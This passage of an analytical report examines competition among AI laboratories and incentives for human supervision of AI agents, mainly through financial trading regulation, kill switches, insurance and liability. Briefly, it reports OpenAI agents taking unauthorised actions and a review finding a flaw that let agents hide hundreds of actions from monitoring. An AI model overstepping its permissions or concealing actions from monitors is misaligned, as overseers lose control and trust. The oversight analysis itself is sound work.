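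The policy change is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than the UK survey provides for banks, because Anthropic explicitly tied its caution to its position relative to rivals. But Anthropic changed only its promises, and both companies later slowed down in practice.

In the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In September it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra that September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

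In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic then delayed pre-training its next model, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January 2027, as *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November.

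These decisions are good evidence against the strongest form of the competitive argument, which holds that competition prevents any laboratory from slowing down. They are weaker evidence that competition doesn't matter, because the pauses may not have slowed the laboratories' overall work much. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, the computing power allocated to training and experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall, as most of OpenAI's researchers switched to those models.

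Anthropic's delay was also partial, as smaller research projects continued, though Amodei said they would make up for only some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to working on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the article. But a broker also recommended the shares that day and they joined a major index, so we can't infer from the rise how investors viewed the delay.

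A company that cared only about profit would also pause after an accident if the accident convinced it that another was more likely, or would be more expensive, than it had thought. Profit alone could therefore explain OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it.

Some observers nevertheless suspect commercial motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June call for a slowdown came days after it had reportedly filed to go public. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slowdown helps the laboratories, since each new model costs more than the last and investors want to see a path to profit. If he is right, the pauses show that competition pushes laboratories towards speed less strongly than the argument assumes, not that companies are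 resisting competition.

The companies also slowed down around the same time, which reduced the risk for each. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. But the laboratories had no formal agreement, so any of them could have sped up again. UA.News reports that an agreement between rivals to slow down might count as illegal collusion, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. OpenAI's researchers also warned that without shared safety rules, careful companies would lose to reckless ones. A long pause by one laboratory while its main rivals carried on would test the premise much better than the pauses so far.

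### How laboratories differ from trading firms

| | Trading desk | Quantitative research group | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| When errors appear | Often within minutes or days | Often after years | Perhaps months later, or in a later model |
| Outside supervision | Regulators, exchanges and brokers | Mainly clients, before anyone trades | Mostly voluntary |
| Prize for being first | Many small profits | Profit until the signal fades | A large share of a fast-growing market |
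| Who bears a failure | Owners and other investors | The fund and its clients | Owners, customers and the public |

Knight Capital discovered its software fault in under an hour and lost $460 million. A laboratory could take much longer to discover that its agents had made a mistake training a model, and by then the model might have helped to build the next one. The drawbacks of caution can also take time to appear. UA.News, citing Yahoo Finance, reports that if Anthropic's delay continues past January, its effects may not show up until the second half of 2027.

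AI laboratories have less compulsory supervision than banks. UK regulators fined Citigroup for weak trading controls, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. Voluntary checks can still find serious problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it relied on, but the reviewers had not verified this.

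Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. If it does, the evaluators may see more of Anthropic's supervision than a pension fund sees of a hedge fund's on a two-day visit.

AI laboratories also compete for much more money. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times that of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investor site. By comparison, all the races to trade first in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year. Customers can also switch laboratories quickly. Among US businesses that use the payments company Ramp, 44.8% pay for Anthropic's models and 40.6% for OpenAI's, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI only in April. A laboratory that falls behind could therefore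 lose a lot of business within months, although the market has so far supported at least two large winners.

The owners of a valuable company have more to lose from an accident. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, so one more percentage point in the yearly risk of losing everything would cost its owners an average of $15 billion a year. They therefore have a much stronger reason to pay for supervision than the owners of the imaginary trading firm, who had only $400 million to lose. But they can't lose more than their shares are worth, and a disaster like the one in the race model would cost everyone else far more than that.

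## Rules and contracts that change the incentive

The imaginary firm dropped human approval because this saved $3 million a year and added only $2 million to its own expected annual losses, an expected net gain of $1 million a year. Lawmakers, clients and insurers can reverse that choice by reducing the firm's gain, making it bear more of the loss, or finding out how well it supervises. They can also make failures rarer, but this doesn't give the firm a reason to keep human approval.

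### How to close a gap of $1 million

Suppose half of the $3 million gain comes from trades and clients that the firm would otherwise lose to rivals without approvers. If a rule required every rival to keep an approver too, the gain would fall to $1.5 million, and the firm would keep its approver. Batch auctions also reduce the gain because they make speed less valuable.

The firm bore 20% of a $1 billion loss. If the law made it bear more than 30%, the extra percentage point of yearly risk would cost it over $3 million a year, and it would again keep the approver. It would also keep her if clients could check that she was there and paid more than $1 million a year extra for her.

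Most trading law instead tries to reduce the chance of failure. Suppose separate software blocks any order above a fixed size, so that dropping approval adds only 0.2 percentage points of risk instead of one. The firm's added loss falls from $2 million to $400,000, which makes dropping approval more attractive. But the added loss to everyone falls from $10 million to $2 million, which is less than the $3 million saved. Dropping approval is then the right choice, provided that the saving doesn't come at other traders' expense.

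### What trading law requires

The US Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010, covers brokers that send orders to an exchange for themselves or their customers. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders whose price or size looks mistaken, and apparent duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them, but the rule does not require anyone to approve individual trades. A hedge fund's AI agent can reach a US stock exchange only through a broker, so its orders must pass these checks too.

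Article 17 of the European Union securities law MiFID II governs algorithmic trading, defined as trading in which a computer decides matters such as timing, price or quantity "with limited or no human intervention". EU law therefore allows trades that nobody has approved, on certain conditions. RTS 6, a technical standard from 2017, requires firms to test algorithms away from the live market and limit the price, value and number of their orders. The trader in charge and independent risk staff must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts arriving within five seconds. The firm also needs a kill function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

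RTS 6 requires human approval at some points. Someone chosen by senior management must approve each new algorithm and each substantial update. After a set number of repeated executions, a strategy must stop until a member of staff restarts it. If a limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, a designated person must authorise the exception. These requirements suit an algorithm that changes twice a year much better than an agent that rewrites its strategy every day, because the agent might need daily approval. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

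The EU definition of algorithmic trading may also give some firms a reason to keep human approval. If a person properly reviews every order, the definition probably doesn't apply, but a firm that stops reviewing takes on the cost of testing, monitoring and reporting to its regulator. If this cost the imaginary firm $1.2 million a year, its gain from dropping approval would fall to $1.8 million and it would keep the approver. A firm that already runs execution algorithms, however, has paid most of this cost.

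Under the UK's Senior Managers regime, if a firm breaks a rule, regulators can punish the senior manager responsible for that area if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has never required managers to perform every activity themselves, as PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* points out, so a manager can delegate trading to an agent as she would to a trader. But she can't rely on a supplier's word alone. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over his supervision of the supplier behind a failed IT migration. Most UK firms rely on suppliers' assurances for their most important bought-in AI systems, so other managers could face the same criticism.

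The EU's AI Act adds few rules for AI trading systems, because its list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading securities. The list does include scoring individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. For credit scoring, a person must be able to understand the system, override it and stop it, but doesn't have to approve each decision.

| Law | Must a person approve each trade? | What it requires | What it mainly changes |
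|---|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | No | Automatic checks before each order | Chance of failure |
| MiFID II, Article 17 | No | Testing, limits, monitoring, a kill function and approval of each algorithm | Chance of failure |
| UK Senior Managers regime | No | Reasonable steps by a named manager | Loss that the manager bears |
| EU AI Act | No | No high-risk duties for trading systems | Very little in trading |

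### Why inspections can deter more than fines after accidents

Suppose a firm gains $1 million a year by leaving out a legally required check, and then has a 2% chance of a failure each year. If the regulator acts only after failures, a $12 million fine, the amount Knight Capital paid, costs the firm an average of $240,000 a year, so it leaves the check out. If the regulator instead inspects firms and has a 10% chance each year of finding the gap, the same fine costs an average of $1.2 million a year, so the firm installs the check. Inspections also let the regulator fine the firm while it can still pay, before a failure can wipe out its capital.

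The same is true of personal penalties. In an earlier example, a manager's bonus rose by $800,000 a year when she dropped supervision. If a ban from the industry would cost her $5 million in future pay, she keeps supervision only if the yearly chance of a ban exceeds 16%, far above the 2% chance of a failure.

Regulators have too few staff to inspect every firm often, and the FCA hopes AI will help. According to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), the FCA is building an agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report trades in wholesale markets, using data that grow by a billion rows a day. The agent could make market abuse much easier to detect. But trade reports don't record whether anyone read the proposals behind the trades, so the FCA would still need to ask for approval logs or visit the firm.

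### New rules or existing ones

Parliament's Treasury Committee and the Bank of England disagreed publicly in 2026 about whether existing law is enough. In January, the committee criticised the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury (Ropes & Gray, 2026). *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), published in April, rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden defended rules that apply equally to all technologies, but said the Bank was reviewing whether AI needed further guardrails.

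By 30 June she had become more doubtful. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed. CNA reported this as a signal that AI needs bespoke regulation. The speech is more tentative, and Breeden raised market-wide kill switches only as one of several ideas researchers could explore in simulations. The Bank is running such simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

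Jonathan Hall did not ask for new rules in his November speech, a position that Legal 500 describes as consistent with recent comments by Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, by Milliken and Seers, reports that Bailey also said that month that the UK had "made good choices" about scrutinising senior financial executives. He was answering a question about US corporate governance, so the remark is only indirect evidence of his views on AI agents. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October that his priority was to use the powers he already had.

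How well existing law works depends on whether the danger comes from one firm or from many firms acting at once. If a bank's agent sends $1 billion of mistaken orders, the regulator can fine the bank, question a manager and point to a missing limit. But if agents at 50 funds sell the same share at the same moment, each within its limits, probably nobody has broken a rule. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has warned that agents could add to market stress even when each works as its owner intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) takes a similar view. He considers the present framework sound but thinks regulators need to watch the whole system as well as individual firms.

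Hall and Bailey therefore have the better case on supervision inside firms, where existing duties are broad and the main weakness is enforcement. But a firm that bears a tenth of the damage from selling alongside others can comply with every rule and still take too much risk, so Breeden is more convincing on herding. Neither side proposes that a person should approve every trade.

### What regulators now expect of firms

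The FCA published its expectations for AI agents on 24 November. Firms and their senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they build it or buy it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. They must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress. The FCA doesn't require a person to approve each action. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* notes that the FCA can fine firms, ban individuals or prosecute, but only for breaches of existing rules.

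In March, the FCA asked fund managers for clear governance, oversight and risk management of AI, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. Because this expectation is broad, a firm could meet it by hiring an independent tester for its agent or, more cheaply, by writing a policy and appointing a committee that meets twice a year.

The FSB's June draft, which PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reported as a call for safeguards, suggests that one or two people approve large transactions. That is closer to requiring approval, but the FSB can't make law, so its practices bind firms only where national regulators adopt them.

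According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee said in November that the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, and that safeguards should grow as firms give agents more authority. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both alone and in groups.

Business Quarter also reports that 46% of firms in the October survey had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy". Few of these agents can be placing trades or making payments, since fewer than 10% of firms expected any to do so. But a firm that already lets an agent act within limits can give it more autonomy by relaxing the limits, without buying anything new, so the 2% figure for firms with broadly autonomous agents is less reassuring than it looks.

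American regulators also rely mostly on existing rules. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing AI. It creates no new requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026). Examiners are to give closer scrutiny to systems that have more autonomy or could do more damage, so a simple program that can make payments may get more attention than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do. It may affect banks' incentives mainly by making examiners more likely to ask who is supervising an agent.

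The SEC proposed rules in 2023 on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software, but withdrew them in June 2025. The CFTC, which regulates futures, proposed detailed rules for automated traders in 2015, dropped them in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead. Its staff said in December 2024 that existing duties apply to AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, had taken a similar position in June 2024. In December 2025 it suggested, but did not require, that firms consider where an agent needs a human in the loop. FINRA does require the people who design or significantly change trading algorithms to register as securities traders, so it can discipline them personally.

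### When a kill switch removes the buyers

A firm's own kill switch limits the damage from a faulty system but doesn't reverse the trades already made. Cancelling Knight's unexecuted orders would have stopped new trades but still left the firm holding billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Stopping a system that has bought one share but not yet sold another as a hedge could even increase the firm's risk. The firm therefore needs someone who knows how to close the remaining positions by hand, which is harder to arrange if it has dismissed its traders.

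A switch for the whole market raises a bigger problem, because using it can remove buyers and make prices fall further. Suppose ten market makers are each ready to buy 10,000 shares within 1% of the last price. Seven of them use the same AI model, and a regulator who suspects a fault switches it off. If pension funds then want to sell 60,000 shares, the remaining three market makers will buy only 30,000 within that range, so the price falls by more than 1%. All ten together could have bought the full 60,000 within 1%.

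But if the fault had made those seven firms sell 10,000 shares each instead of buying, the three healthy firms would have faced 130,000 shares for sale. Switching the model off would have reduced that to 60,000. Whether a kill switch helps depends on what the agents are doing when it is used, and the regulator may have only seconds to find out.

In the flash crash of 2010, many automated traders paused their systems when prices moved beyond preset limits. This was a sensible way for each to protect itself, but together they removed buyers from a falling market. The five-second halt in futures trading stopped everyone at once, including sellers, and gave buyers time to return.

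A halt can also cause selling if traders see it coming. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the halt could trap them, and the regulator suspended the rule after four days. AI agents could react the same way, but faster, if they learned when a kill switch would stop them.

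A regulator who wanted to switch off one supplier's model would also first need to know which firms were using it. MiFID II requires firms to label algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm that produced them, but not to say whose language model the algorithm runs on. A short trading halt for everyone, followed by an auction, avoids this problem, and so does a switch that blocks only orders that would increase a firm's position. Either could still hurt an investor who urgently needs to trade.

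### Investors, brokers, insurers and bonuses

A large investor can make human supervision a condition of investing. Many fund contracts already let clients withdraw if a named manager leaves, and a similar clause could let them withdraw if the fund's staff stop approving trades. If clients withdrew $100 million, a fund that charges 1% would lose $1 million a year in fees, enough to close the gap in the opening example. But the clause works only if clients find out that approvals have stopped, so they would also need the right to inspect the approval logs.

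Prime brokers can limit the size of a fund's positions. Halving the positions halves both the damage from a faulty agent and the profit from trading faster. The limit may therefore not change how much the fund supervises the agent, but other people lose less when the agent fails.

Insurance can weaken supervision as well as strengthen it. Suppose the firm in the opening example insures its $200 million share of the loss. If the insurer can't tell whether anyone approves trades, it charges the same premium either way, and the firm's gain from dropping approval grows from $1 million a year to $3 million. If the insurer can tell, it raises the premium by about $2 million when approval stops, and the gain stays at about $1 million. The firm would keep approval only if the policy also covered the other $800 million of damage, because stopping would then raise the premium by about $10 million.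 Firms have little reason to buy such a policy unless the law requires it, as it requires drivers to insure against injuring others. Insurers may not want to sell it either. In 2025 several US insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought regulators' permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies.

Reclaiming bonuses makes a manager bear more of the loss. UK banking rules introduced in 2015 let banks take back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. If the manager with the $2.8 million bonus had to repay seven years of bonuses after a failure, she would lose $19.6 million. One more percentage point of yearly risk would then cost her $196,000 on average, still far less than the $800,000 she gains by dropping supervision. The rules would deter her more if the bank could also reclaim bonuses when it found that she had skipped a required control, even if no accident had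 happened. US rules are narrower. Listed companies must reclaim executives' pay when it was based on misstated accounts, but a trading loss doesn't trigger this if the accounts were correct.

Firms also try to share the risk with their AI suppliers. Lewis Silkin reports that UK firms are seeking rights to audit a supplier's system, notice of changes to the model and terms on who pays when something goes wrong. Audit rights and notice of changes help a firm see what it is supervising. The payment terms may be worth little if the supplier caps its liability, because a cap of $500,000 would cover 0.05% of a $1 billion loss. In November 2024 UK regulators published rules for overseeing critical suppliers directly, but these apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. It had designated none when Breeden replied to the committee in April 2026.

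Some contracts shift losses away from the party that could prevent them. Several large US banks have changed their terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do, while others have blocked or restricted such agents, according to The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be ‘let loose’ on customers’ life savings*. Customers who bear the loss have more reason to watch their agents, but the bank, which is usually better at spotting a suspicious payment, has less reason to check the agent's instructions. Mastercard and Google have developed a system that passes the customer's original instructions along with the payment, which would at least help a court decide whether the customer or the agent made the mistake.

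### Activity that moves and people who only sign

A strict rule may push trading to places where it doesn't apply. If human approval costs a fund $3 million a year and moving abroad costs $1 million, the fund has a reason to move. The Market Access Rule is hard to escape by moving abroad, because a fund in any country has to go through a US broker to reach a US stock exchange. Rules work best when they apply at a point like this that traders have to pass through. Cryptocurrency platforms often have no comparable point, and some of the largest losses from trading bots in 2026 happened on those platforms.

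*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post by staff on the Bank of England's blog Bank Underground, proposes that authorities prepare powers to cut agents off from the financial system in high-risk situations. It also suggests that consumer regulators might register digital wallets that agents control. The authorities could relax these controls if fears about agents proved exaggerated. An agent that can't make payments can't do much financial damage, but the power to block payments could be misused, and a mistaken block could stop thousands of legitimate purchases.

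Financial activity can also move outside regulation while staying in the same country. Rathi told the Treasury Committee that AI tools offering general financial information rather than individual advice are currently unregulated, and that Parliament may eventually have to change what regulation covers. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that in November the FCA warned technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them if their agents offer regulated services. The warning came on the day Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. Muse was downloaded more than 10 million times in about two months, so millions of people may already depend on an agent by the time regulators decide it needs authorisation.

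If the law did require a person to approve every trade, a firm could comply by hiring someone to click through 2,000 proposals a day. Making that person personally liable would give them a reason to read the proposals, but they still wouldn't have enough time. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely control while the company that designed the job is protected.

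Regulators could instead set a standard for results, such as requiring approvers to catch eight out of ten faulty proposals planted among the real ones. Someone who approves everything would catch none, and someone who rejects a tenth of proposals at random would catch one in ten on average. Firms would have to give approvers enough time to pass, so the rule would cost more to follow, but it would be much harder to satisfy by just signing off. None of the laws in the table sets such a test.

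### Whether the rules have changed what firms do

Chakrabarty, Jain, Shkilko and Sokolov compared US trading before and after the Market Access Rule, which banned unfiltered access to exchanges, took effect in 2011. They found that high-speed order activity fell and liquidity improved. This is good evidence that a rule on market access can slow a race for speed without harming other investors, although other things in the market also changed that year.

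The rule has been less successful at making every broker's checks effective. Knight's accident came a year after the rule took effect. Merrill Lynch had the limits the rule required, but the SEC fined it $12.5 million in 2016 because they were too loose to prevent a series of sudden price swings. For one company whose trading volume was about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill would have allowed a single order for 5 million shares.

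Evidence on personal liability comes mostly from firms. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of firms said that the Senior Managers regime had improved individuals' behaviour. This is weaker evidence than a measured change in behaviour, and the firms were answering the regulator that enforces the regime.

Rules on AI agents are too new for anyone to compare accidents before and after they took effect, so the best evidence so far is indirect. If risk staff are cautious partly to satisfy regulators, as firms told the Bank of England, firms probably already supervise agents more strictly than they would if they considered only their own trading losses. But firms check agents more before deployment than after it, so they may be putting most of their effort into checks that a regulator can easily ask to see documented, and less into supervising agents as they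 make decisions.
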